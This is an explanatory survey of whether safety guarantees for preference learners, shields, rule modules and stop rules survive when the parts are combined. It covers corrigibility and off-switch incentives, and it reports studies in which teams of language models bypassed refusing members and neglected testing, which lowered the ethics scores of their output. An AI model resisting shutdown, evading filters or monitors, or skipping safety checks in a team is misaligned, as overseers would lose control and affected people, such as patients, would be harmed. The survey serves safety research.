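# Combining preference-learning agents with planners, search and rules: do the safety properties carry over?

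## The components, and what it means for a hybrid to inherit a safety property

A preference learner is the part of an AI system that infers what people want from their choices, corrections, comparisons or demonstrations. Engineers usually combine it with something else, such as a planner that works out which actions to take, a filter that blocks certain actions, or a fixed rule about when to shut down, to form a hybrid. Researchers have proved or measured safety properties for the separate parts. For example, some preference learners have an incentive to let a person switch them off, and some filters come with a proof that a given accident cannot happen. Each of these is a component guarantee, meaning that it holds for one part alone and only under stated assumptions. A hybrid inherits a component guarantee if the guarantee still holds when the part is used inside the larger system.

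### The robot's decision problem

To study how robots learn preferences, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses a task like having a robot arm carry a mug of coffee across a table, past an open laptop and a person sitting nearby.

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, including the tilt of the mug and the positions of the gripper, the laptop and the person. An action is something the robot can do next, such as moving the gripper five centimetres to the left. Each action leads to a new state that depends partly on chance. For example, a fast movement might spill coffee one time in twenty. The reward is a number for each step, high if the mug travels upright towards its destination and low if it passes over the keyboard. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state.

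Together these make up a Markov decision process, written $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ and $A$ are the sets of states and actions, $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that is five steps away counts for about 5.9 now. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. (If spilling depends on how full the mug is, the fill level has to be part of the state.) The best policy is the one with the highest expected total,

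$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The same frame fits a language model. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, take the state to be the text so far and the action to be the next token, a word or fragment of a word. The transition appends the token, so it is known exactly. The reward is missing, because nobody has a formula for a good answer. The robot's reward is missing too, because how bad it is to pass twenty centimetres from the laptop depends on the laptop's owner, who has never written it down. In both cases, a preference learner estimates the missing reward.

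### From comparisons to a reward model

People are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a good one, which is why, as Sun and van der Schaar note, comparisons have become the usual data for preference learning. The designer repeatedly shows a person two routes for the mug and asks which is preferable, then uses the answers to fit a reward model, a function that scores routes by how much people are predicted to prefer them.

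The link between scores and answers is usually the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. If option $i$ has score $r_i$ and option $j$ has score $r_j$, the probability that a person prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

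Suppose the detour around the laptop scores 2.0 and the shortcut over the keyboard scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that the person picks the detour 82 per cent of the time. If the scores were equal, it would predict 50 per cent. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that the person perceives each option's true reward plus a random error and picks the option whose reward looks higher. If the errors are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry formula.

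To fit the model, the designer works backwards from answers to scores, choosing the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. This means maximising the sum of $\log P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected})$ over all comparisons. If the person took the detour in 82 of 100 comparisons, the best-fitting difference in scores is $\ln(82/18)$, or about 1.5. A real system has far too many routes to fit a separate score for each, so the model computes scores from features. Merker and colleagues use a weighted sum of quantities such as the mug's distance from the laptop, its height above the table, its distance from the person and how upright it is. Language-model developers use a neural network that takes the prompt and the response as input. Both kinds of model can score options that nobody has compared.

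The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves all the predictions unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot fix where zero lies, and Zeng and colleagues remove the ambiguity by setting the score of one reference action. This matters when another component uses the scores, because an instruction like "block every route that scores below zero" has no definite meaning until someone decides what zero stands for.

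The model also makes assumptions about people, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists: preferences are transitive, a single number captures them, only the difference between two options' numbers affects the choice, and separate comparisons are independent, regardless of who judges them. People can violate any of these. Fang and colleagues point out that no set of scores can reproduce the preferences of someone who prefers route A to B, B to C and C to A.

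### A posterior instead of a single guess

The procedure above returns a point estimate, one best guess about what the person wants. Bayesian preference inference uses the same comparisons, and often the same Bradley–Terry formula, but keeps a probability for every candidate reward function. It starts from a prior, the probabilities before any evidence, and multiplies each one by how well that candidate predicted the answers. After rescaling so that they sum to one, the result is the posterior:

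$$P(w \mid D) \propto P(D \mid w)\,P(w),$$

where $w$ stands for the parameters of the reward function and $D$ for the data.

In an example with only two candidates, "careful" and "hurried", each has probability one half before any questions. The detour beats the shortcut by 1.5 under "careful" and loses to it by 1.5 under "hurried". If the person picks the detour once, the probability of "careful" rises to 82 per cent. If the person picks it three times in a row, the probability rises to 99 per cent. A point estimate would be "careful" in both cases, so a component that received only that estimate would have no way to distinguish them.

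For realistic reward functions, the posterior has no closed form. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, instead sample from it with an algorithm that moves among reward functions and visits each in proportion to its probability. They first train a neural network to extract features, then freeze all but its last layer, which makes sampling fast enough to produce 100,000 reward functions in five minutes on a personal laptop. By contrast, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an ordinary neural reward model, in Bayesian terms, as a distribution with all its probability on a single point, which cannot represent uncertainty.

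### Planners, searches, rules and shields

A planner takes a model of the environment and a way of scoring outcomes, and computes the course of action with the highest expected total score. In the mug example, it would compare whole paths across the table rather than single movements.

A search procedure generates candidates, scores them and keeps the best. For example, a language model might write sixteen answers to a question, and a reward model might pick the one the user sees. Go programs do a more elaborate version of this when they search through a tree of possible moves. The boundary between search and planning is blurry, but it matters more here that both take the score as given.

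A rule module holds statements that people wrote in logic or code, such as "if the person says stop, stop", and applies them to the current situation. The statements form a specification, a precise account of what the system must or must not do.

A shield is a filter that blocks or replaces unsafe actions. Engineers compute it in advance from a specification and a simplified model of the environment. Unlike a list of banned actions, it accounts for what an action can lead to. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff. The car has to brake long before the edge, so the shield must rule out every state from which going over is unavoidable.

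### Ways of joining the parts

In the most common hybrid, learned scores feed a planner or a search. Sun and van der Schaar describe the standard recipe for language models, in which developers fit a reward model, freeze it, and then train the language model to produce text that scores highly. Developers can instead leave the language model unchanged and use the scores to discard poor answers when the model is used. The interface, meaning whatever one component passes to another, is usually a single number per option. It could be a whole posterior, but then the planner needs a way to use it.

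Alternatively, a filter can sit after the learner and either pass through each action the robot proposes or substitute another. The interface carries actions, and the filter needs no access to the reasoning behind them. Alshiekh and colleagues also describe a variant that acts earlier, giving the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends a related design for vehicles and drones. A monitor watches the capable but unverified controller, and control switches to a simpler, verified one when the monitor detects that the conditions for safe operation no longer hold.

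A designer can also build a fixed rule into the problem the learner solves. The robot then maximises its learned reward subject to a constraint, such as that a stop command ends the task whatever the posterior looks like. On a given day, this may produce the same behaviour as an external filter, but the robot takes the rule into account when it plans its route. With an external filter, it can keep proposing the shortcut and having it blocked.

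The remaining pattern ranks objectives. The system compares options on the most important objective and consults the next only to break ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. It implements the ranking as a weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that a lower objective cannot outweigh a higher one. This requires a limit on the task's reward. If delivering coffee is worth at most 10 points and obeying a stop command is worth 11, the system always obeys. If obeying is worth only 5, the system ignores the command when the delivery is worth more than 5.

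### What counts as a safety property

The strictest property is that the system never reaches a forbidden state on any run. For example, the mug is never above the keyboard. Alshiekh and colleagues summarise such a specification as "something bad should never happen". Formally, every run that violates it contains a moment after which no continuation can repair the violation. The bad thing can be a single state or a sequence of states. Their examples include a tank whose water level must never fall below one litre, and a valve that must stay open for at least three seconds whenever it opens.

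Real machines often cannot meet that standard. If the arm's motor slips once in ten thousand movements, nearly every movement near the laptop carries some risk, and a shield that blocked all risky actions might block most of what the robot can do. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) therefore states a weaker property, that the system reaches a bad state with probability at most $\lambda$. This bound is of little use unless it specifies the period it covers. A 1 per cent chance of an accident per trip, for example, means a 99 per cent chance of at least one accident over 500 independent trips.

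This also differs from limiting the average cost, another common formulation. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost limit can imply a probability limit but that the two are not equivalent. If the robot enters the keyboard zone on one trip in twenty and stays for forty steps each time, the probability of entering is 5 per cent and the expected time in the zone is two steps per trip. A limit of two expected steps would also allow a robot that spends two steps in the zone on every trip.

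Another kind of safety property is that the agent has no incentive to resist correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out several versions. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues asked for "corrigible" agents, which tolerate or assist attempts to alter them or turn them off, do not deceive their programmers, repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them as the system changes. Elliott Thornley's narrower version from 2024 requires an agent to shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, to neither prevent nor cause the pressing, and otherwise to pursue its goals competently. The last requirement rules out agents that do nothing, such as a robot that never moves. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown, arguing that an agent about to do great harm might rightly encourage people to stop it.

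An incentive depends on which options the agent ranks higher, so a record of visited states is not enough to determine whether the agent has one. For example, a robot that cannot reach its own off switch will never disable it, but may still rank disabling it above leaving it alone. Researchers commonly study such incentives in the off-switch game, a small mathematical model in which a machine can let a person turn it off.

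Finally, the agent's uncertainty should be accurate. Of the claims about people's wishes to which it gives 90 per cent probability, about nine in ten should be true. Brown and colleagues use a related formal target. For a given policy, they seek a lower bound, computed from the data, on its performance under the person's true reward function. The bound should hold with probability $1 - \delta$, or 95 per cent of the time when $\delta = 0.05$.

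A posterior alone does not guarantee this. Merker and colleagues describe a user who teaches the mug task while paying little attention to how close the cup comes to the person. The resulting posterior is trustworthy about the laptop but misleading about the person, and its confidence may not indicate which part to trust.

### Inheritance

Suppose component A has property S under assumptions X, component B has property T under assumptions Y, and an interface joins them into a hybrid. The question is which properties the hybrid satisfies, and under what assumptions. It inherits A's guarantee if S still holds for the whole hybrid.

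Software verification has a method for questions of this form, assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) traces to the computer scientist Amir Pnueli. Each component comes with a contract, a pair of assumptions and guarantees. Incer, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Pacti*, make this exact by treating a component as the set of behaviours it can show. Component A fulfils the contract $(X, S)$ if S holds whenever A operates in an environment that meets X. Joining two components leaves only the behaviours that both allow, and the joint guarantee is

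$$(S \cup \lnot X) \cap (T \cup \lnot Y).$$

In other words, either X fails or S holds, and either Y fails or T holds. To conclude that S holds, we have to show that X does. Any part of X that concerns the outside world remains an assumption of the whole hybrid, and any part that concerns B has to follow from what B guarantees.

Suppose A is a shield that keeps the mug from passing over the keyboard, provided that the camera can see the laptop and the arm moves as the shield's model predicts. B is a preference learner with a planner, and it guarantees only that its scores fit the person's comparisons. The shield's second condition depends on the hardware, but the first depends partly on B, because B moves the arm and the arm can block the camera's view. B's guarantee doesn't rule this out, so S does not yet follow for the hybrid. The designer could add a guarantee that the arm stays clear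 of the camera, or redesign the shield to halt the robot whenever the view is blocked.

Assumptions can also fail at the interface between components, even when each component works as designed. Suppose a preference learner accepts correction only if whatever chooses the actions takes its whole posterior into account, but the planner accepts only one score per action. The planner then doesn't receive the whole posterior, so the assumption fails. Zheng and colleagues warn about this kind of loss and want an interface to specify units, time limits, uncertainty and how to report "unknown", as well as a data format.

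If an assumption fails in the hybrid, the proof of S no longer applies. The hybrid may still have S for some other reason, but someone would have to show that separately.

A system that behaves partly at random may satisfy a contract on some runs and not others. *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, defines the probability that a run satisfies a contract, meaning that if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold too. A run in which the assumptions fail therefore counts as satisfying the contract. A robot could satisfy its contract on 99 per cent of runs, including some in which the arm blocked the camera and the mug went straight over the keyboard.

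## Arguments for and against hybrids, and when component guarantees add up

### Why people combine learned and rule-based parts

The usual argument for hybrids is that learned and rule-based methods fail in different ways. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference, drawing on work to automate aerospace engineering at the company MSBAI. Engineers can verify a system against explicit rules, but rules fail in situations their writers did not anticipate. Learned models handle messy data better, but they do not reliably stay within hard limits, and their failures are hard to predict. For example, a vision system trained on summer photographs may behave differently once the leaves change colour.

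In the mug task, a preference learner might infer from a few comparisons that the owner dislikes having liquids near a passport, even though no rule mentions passports. But a rule that stops the mug from crossing the keyboard works even if the learner is wrong about what the owner wants. A fixed stop rule has the same advantage for shutdown, because it doesn't depend on the learner's model of people. Ryan Carey has constructed examples in which a preference learner ignores a command to stop because that model is mistaken.

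Grosvenor and colleagues found some evidence that the combination is useful. In their system, learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks each one against hard limits, and a physics solver provides the final check. When they applied it to airflow simulations of unfamiliar aircraft shapes, the share that converged rose from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 attempts. Removing the rule-based layer lowered the score by 13 percentage points on a measure of how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. These results are weaker evidence about safety, because a simulation that fails to converge does not harm anyone.

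People can also check a small rule module far more thoroughly than a large learned model. A module with twenty yes-or-no inputs has about a million possible input combinations, and a computer can try them all in seconds. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has more than $10^{24{,}000}$ possible values, so nobody can test a network that reads such images in the same way. (Some proof techniques cover whole regions of inputs at once, but they generally become harder to apply as networks grow.)

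### Rice's theorem and systems built from proved parts

A more ambitious argument is that designers could build the whole system from parts that come with proofs. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) starts from Rice's theorem, a classical result in computer science about properties of what a program does, as opposed to properties of its code, such as length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. "Never produces a harmful output" is such a property, so no universal checker for it can exist.

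To see why, suppose someone built a universal checker. An adversary could then write a program that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the program's own code. If the checker classifies the program as safe, the program produces a harmful output on at least one input. If the checker classifies the program as unsafe, the program produces only harmless outputs, so the checker is wrong in both cases.

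The theorem rules out a method that works for arbitrary programs, but it allows proofs about particular ones. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend choosing programs for which a proof is available. The designer starts with a finite set of models that have the desired property and a finite set of operations that preserve it. Anything built from these in finitely many steps also has the property. Their main example is halting, the property of always finishing. Each layer of an ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a network with finitely many layers always halts.

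If two layers each halt, running one after the other also halts, but many safety properties do not carry over in this way. Suppose the mug robot has two movements, and neither spills coffee if the mug starts upright. If the first movement ends with the mug tilted, performing the second immediately afterwards may spill the coffee. The designer also has to prove that the first movement ends with the mug upright.

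Melo and colleagues also describe a construction that avoids proofs about the model. A function called the judge takes an input and an output and returns true or false. Whenever the judge rejects the model's output, the system returns a default output that the judge accepts. If the model always halts, every output of the combined system therefore satisfies the judge, regardless of the model's size or training.

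### Who writes the judge, and what is inside the learner

The obvious objection is that someone has to write the judge. Melo and colleagues assume it exists and acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. People turned to preference learning because they couldn't write down what they wanted, so a hybrid that needs a complete judge of human values has the same problem.

A designer could use a learned reward model as the judge, but then the proof shows only that every output passes the reward model. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, the published version of the paper, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) write that a reward model plays a similar role to the judge, but that what it has learned depends on the quality and coverage of its training data and may not generalise to all inputs.

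How serious this is depends on how much of the danger people can describe without describing all of their values. "The mug never passes over the keyboard" is a short rule, provided a camera can find the keyboard, but "the robot never does anything the owner would mind" requires the whole judge of what the owner would mind. Designers could prove that a hybrid follows the first rule, but they would have only a learned estimate of whether it follows the second. That seems worthwhile where the worst accidents are easy to describe, such as two aircraft colliding. It helps less with an assistant that gives advice, because whether advice is manipulative depends on the reader and the circumstances, and nobody has a short rule for it.

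Another objection is that deep learning may not produce the agent assumed in arguments that a preference learner will accept correction. That agent is uncertain about what people want and reduces its uncertainty by observing them. Training searches a huge space of possible programs for one that scores well on the training data, and many different programs behave identically on the training inputs. Some might track their uncertainty about what people want, while others might pursue a fixed goal that happens to produce the same answers. A theorem about agents that track their uncertainty doesn't apply to a program with a fixed goal, and adding a rule module doesn't change which kind of program training found.

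This objection is weaker when engineers write the inference step themselves. For example, the reward learner that Brown and colleagues built computes an explicit posterior that a planner could use. But it relies on features that a neural network learned and nobody designed. If those features leave out something people care about, the posterior cannot represent it.

If a system's capabilities come mostly from an explicit planner, the designer can require that planner to use the posterior, but if one large network does the planning internally, there is no obvious place to impose that requirement.

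### What a loop does to a checked model

Melo and colleagues point out a limit of their own proposal, which is that an agent may not halt even if each run of its language model does. A language model stops writing when it produces an end token. Nothing guarantees that it will, so developers cap the number of steps. An agent adds a second loop, in which the model chooses an action, receives the result, and runs again.

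If the agent never reaches a final output, the judge may have nothing to evaluate. Even if the agent does halt, a judge that evaluates outputs one at a time may miss their combined effect. For instance, a judge that approves any movement of up to five centimetres would approve each of the ten movements that carry the mug half a metre to the keyboard.

One remedy is a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a fixed number of steps. Stopping is only safe if the final state is safe, and Melo and colleagues suggest having few enough final states, perhaps 32, for specialists to analyse each one. The 2025 version also proposes a cost that rises with running time:

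$$U(t, s) = R(s) - C(t),$$

where $R(s)$ is the reward for reaching state $s$ and $C(t)$ is the cost of still running at time $t$. After some time $T$, the cost must exceed the reward of every state, so that continuing is never worthwhile. This requires an upper limit on $R$, as Nayebi's weighted ranking of objectives does. A learned reward model may give very high scores to unfamiliar outcomes, so the designer would have to impose the limit separately. The remedy also assumes that the agent really does maximise $U$, which is hard to establish for a trained network.

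If a system always halts, an algorithm could in principle determine whether it is aligned, though perhaps not in any reasonable amount of time. A system that halts can still be misaligned.

### Two safe parts that are unsafe together

A guarantee can also fail without any loop. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves this with three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$. Suppose $u_1$ is reading a customer's private files, $u_2$ is emailing anyone, and $f$ is leaking the files. The only rule is that a system with both $u_1$ and $u_2$ can do $f$.

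For any set of capabilities $A$, the closure $\mathrm{cl}(A)$ is everything the system can eventually do. To compute it, start with $A$, add the result of every rule whose prerequisites are all present, and repeat until nothing new appears. A set is safe if its closure does not contain $f$. In this example,

$$\mathrm{cl}(\{u_1\}) = \{u_1\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_2\}) = \{u_2\}, \qquad \mathrm{cl}(\{u_1, u_2\}) = \{u_1, u_2, f\}.$$

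The file reader and the email sender are each safe alone but unsafe together. This failure requires a rule with at least two prerequisites. If every rule had only one, the combined system could reach only what one of the parts could reach alone, so checking each part separately would be enough.

Spera concedes that the mathematics is not new. The same pattern occurs in logic programming and in Petri nets, a standard model of concurrent processes, and security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine individually harmless permissions. Spera says the contribution is applying the idea to AI agents and building an auditing method on it. Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and a provisional patent covers the paper's methods, so there is a commercial interest in the conclusion that agents need this kind of audit.

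Spera also measured how often joint prerequisites occur in practice, using 900 task sequences from two public benchmarks for AI agents that use software tools. Of these sequences, 42.6 per cent contained at least one step that needed several earlier results at once (47.4 per cent in one benchmark and 36.5 per cent in the other). Most such steps are presumably mundane, like needing both a price and a visa check before booking a flight. The structure in the theorem is therefore common, but the figure does not measure how often it leads to anything forbidden. The figure also depends on an automated labelling rule. Two people checked a tenth of the sample and agreed well with each other on the first benchmark, but Spera acknowledges that the rule may systematically overcount or undercount. Replications on two other benchmarks were still pending.

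Spera concludes that validating components individually gives no formal guarantee that the whole system is safe, however carefully people design the components. This is right if validation covers only what each component can do alone, but too strong if it also covers how the component behaves alongside others. For example, an email sender that provably never sends anything from a private file remains safe next to a file reader.

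The theorem doesn't rule out checking the whole system, and Spera provides a check that works. It pools all the components' capabilities, computes their closure, and tests whether the closure contains $f$. With $n$ capabilities, $m$ rules and at most $k$ prerequisites per rule, this takes on the order of $n + mk$ steps. For 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules with four prerequisites each, that is about 21,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer. The difficult part is writing down the rules, because the check will miss any route to $f$ that nobody has listed.

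(One of the paper's other theorems appears to be wrong. It would make it computationally hard to decide whether a combination is a minimal unsafe one, meaning that removing any single capability makes it safe. But the closure algorithm settles this quickly, with one run on the combination and one run for each capability removed. Listing all the minimal unsafe combinations could still take very long, since there can be exponentially many.)

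### Contracts that depend on each other

The email sender's extra guarantee is the kind of contract that assume-guarantee reasoning uses. Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, set out when such contracts add up to a guarantee for the whole system. Suppose part $i$ guarantees $M_i$ as long as its surroundings satisfy $E_i$, and the whole system should guarantee $M$ as long as the outside world satisfies $E$. Their composition principle has three conditions:

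1. If every part delivers its guarantee $M_i$, then $M$ holds.
2. If the outside world satisfies $E$ and every part delivers its guarantee, then every assumption $E_i$ holds.
3. Each part really does guarantee $M_i$ under assumption $E_i$.

The robot's two movements are a simple case. The first movement guarantees that the mug ends upright, which satisfies the second movement's assumption that it starts upright. The reasoning runs in one direction, from the earlier movement to the later one.

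In many hybrids, it runs in both directions. Suppose the planner guarantees that the arm never blocks the camera (call this $S$), provided that the shield never swings the arm upwards when it replaces an action. The shield guarantees that it never swings the arm upwards (call this $T$), provided that nothing blocks the camera, because it needs the view to choose a good replacement. Each part's assumption is the other part's guarantee. The formula for joint contracts then gives

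$$(S \cup \lnot T) \cap (T \cup \lnot S) = (S \cap T) \cup (\lnot S \cap \lnot T).$$

So either both guarantees hold or both fail, and the formula alone does not tell us which.

Abadi and Lamport show that the guarantees do hold in cases like this one, where both are claims that something never happens. If either guarantee ever failed, there would be a first moment of failure. Up to that moment, both guarantees had held, so both parts were operating under the conditions they assume, and their contracts required them to keep meeting their guarantees. A first failure is therefore impossible, so neither guarantee ever fails.

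This argument needs each part to keep its guarantee for at least one step longer than its assumption holds. Otherwise, both could fail in the same instant. Abadi and Lamport later wrote this requirement into the contract itself, in *Conjoining Specifications*. Another drawback of the older form, "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds", was that it allowed a run in which a part breaks its guarantee before its surroundings break the assumption.

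The argument breaks down for claims that something eventually happens. Suppose the planner will eventually propose a new route if the shield eventually explains why it blocked the old one, and the shield will eventually explain if the planner eventually proposes a new route. Both can wait forever without breaking their contracts. There is no first moment of failure, because the proposal or explanation might always come later.

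The main theorem in the 1993 paper therefore requires the assumptions to be claims that something never happens, although the guarantees can include claims that something eventually will. Designers can often meet this requirement by adding a deadline. "The shield explains within one second" counts as a "never" claim, because once a second has passed without an explanation, nothing later can repair the violation. Similarly, a robot that must "eventually" stop after someone presses the button can keep delaying, but a two-second deadline rules that out. Designers still need some "eventually" claims because a system that does nothing satisfies every "never" claim, as Abadi and Lamport point out.

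Even with a general method, each combination needs its own proof, and some may not have one. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a doctoral thesis on formal limits of AI systems, Guo tries to combine results from four areas. Of the six pairings, Guo proves one, leaves four open, and reports an obstruction to the last, which pairs the area that includes preference learning with the one that covers retrieving information from documents.

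### Properties that compare runs

Abadi and Lamport's theorem covers properties that can be checked one run of the system at a time. In their example, a limit on the average response time within each long run is such a property, but a limit on the average over all possible runs is not, because no single run satisfies or violates it.

We can check "the mug never passes over the keyboard" by watching a single run, but several other safety properties of preference learners can't be checked this way. We need many cases to judge the accuracy of an agent's confidence, and an agent may have an incentive to disable the off switch that never shows in a given run. To check Thornley's requirement that the agent neither prevent nor cause the pressing of the shutdown button, we have to compare runs in which the agent acts differently and see whether the person's decision changes.

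Security researchers have studied a closely related property, noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets have no effect on what other users observe. Joining systems that each have this property does not, in general, produce a system that has it. McCullough (1988) examined this problem in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, and McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, credits McCullough with starting a line of work that the field had struggled with ever since.

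Two small programs that can read a secret bit show how this happens. The first stalls forever if the bit is 1 and otherwise prints "0". The second stalls forever if the bit is 0 and otherwise prints "1". A widely used version of noninterference allows stalling and only forbids a program from printing different things depending on the secret. Both programs satisfy it, because each can print only one value. But if they run side by side, the screen shows the secret bit. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld, in *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems*, prove that this version of the property can fail under parallel composition, even though several practical security tools enforce it.

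Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives composition when there is no feedback between the systems, and gave a method of composition that preserves it when there is. Hybrids with preference learners tend to have a lot of feedback. The robot's actions affect what the person sees, the person's corrections change the posterior, and the posterior changes the next action. Showing that neither the planner nor the learner alone influences whether someone presses the shutdown button is therefore not enough to show that the whole robot doesn't.

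### Adding and multiplying failure probabilities

Probabilities also describe many runs rather than one, but there is a simple way to combine them. If the parts of a system fail with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, then

$$P(\text{at least one part fails}) \le p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n.$$

This is the union bound. If the camera fails on 0.2 per cent of trips, the shield on 0.1 per cent and the motors on 0.3 per cent, then at most 0.6 per cent of trips involve a failure of any of them. The bound holds whether or not the failures are related, because failures that coincide only make the true figure smaller. It becomes useless when there are too many parts. With 200 parts that each fail 1 per cent of the time, the bound is 200 per cent.

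The union bound also works with contracts. If the guarantee $S$ depends on the assumption $X$, then

$$P(S \text{ fails}) \le P(X \text{ fails}) + P(X \text{ holds and } S \text{ fails}).$$

If a shield satisfies its contract on 99 per cent of runs and the contract's assumption holds on 98 per cent, the guarantee fails on at most 3 per cent. But both figures have to hold for the hybrid. If engineers tested the shield with one planner and the camera had a clear view on 98 per cent of runs, a different planner that moves the arm differently could block the view more often.

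People often want a much better number than the union bound can give. Suppose an accident happens only if the learner proposes a dangerous action and the filter also misses it, and each of these occurs on 1 per cent of trips. Multiplying gives 1 in 10,000, but this is only valid if the two failures are independent. The general formula is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{learner fails}) \times P(\text{filter fails} \mid \text{learner fails}),$$

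and if the filter fails in exactly the cases where the learner does, the result is 1 in 100.

A shared cause of failure is enough to lose most of the benefit of having two components. Suppose the learner and the filter each fail on 1 per cent of trips. They use the same camera, and on 0.5 per cent of trips glare blinds it and both fail. On other trips they fail independently. Both then fail on about 1 trip in 200, roughly fifty times the 1 in 10,000 given by multiplying their failure rates.

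Grosvenor and colleagues make a similar point about using one language model to check another, since the two often share a training lineage and blind spots. They cite experience with digital control systems in nuclear plants, where the main worry about shared failures is a software fault present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use differently designed systems. A planner can also create dependence itself, because searching for actions that score highly and pass the filter will tend to find the filter's mistakes.

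### Evidence from teams of language models

Nobody has proved a contract for the behaviour of a large language model, so researchers measure what happens when they combine several models. The closest evidence comes from teams of models, each trained to behave safely on its own. Experiments on these teams test whether a property of the parts carries over to the whole, although the teams are not the learner-and-rules hybrids described above.

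Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on twelve tasks that set a business goal against ethical constraints. Ten of the tasks asked for consulting proposals, based on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better on the business goals but scored 2.92 points lower than single agents on a seven-point ethics scale.

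Refusals account for only about a fifth of this difference. When some members of a team declined to take part in a proposal, as their training intended, the others stopped emailing them and produced it anyway. Among proposals that did address the request, single agents still scored 2.27 points higher.

The connections between agents can affect a system's behavior even when the agents do not change. *Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which agents communicated through learned links instead of text. Training these links on harmless tasks could substantially change how the system responded to harmful requests. Training only the links further, with a safety objective, reduced its compliance with such requests. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that changing only the order in which agents took turns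 caused large swings in outcomes.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that if a group of aligned agents needs a separate notion of group alignment, the guarantee for the individual agents has not carried over to the group. It also cautions that existing studies use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the individual agents were perfectly aligned.

In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues looked for the cause of the gap and ways to close it. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose between catching cases and saving money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the first target required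 treating at least 27 of them. Treating 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient.

In one condition, a single agent did the whole job. In the other, a project manager split it among eight coders, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points below the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. More capable models did not always have larger gaps. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models.

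Srinivasan and colleagues propose diffusion of responsibility as the explanation. Agents in a team kept to their assigned modules. They were less likely to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to fix the problem if they did discover it. In contract terms, each coder's work was acceptable on the assumption that someone else was looking after the safety of the whole program, but no one was doing so.

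To test this, they ran a regression on the sepsis results. They first estimated how much each arrangement improved on the basic team, then how much of that improvement remained after controlling for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it.

| Arrangement | Gain in sepsis cases caught, compared with the basic team | Share of the gain explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
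| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (not statistically significant) | 74% |
| Team with a designated safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both a lead and a specification | 32 points | 62% |

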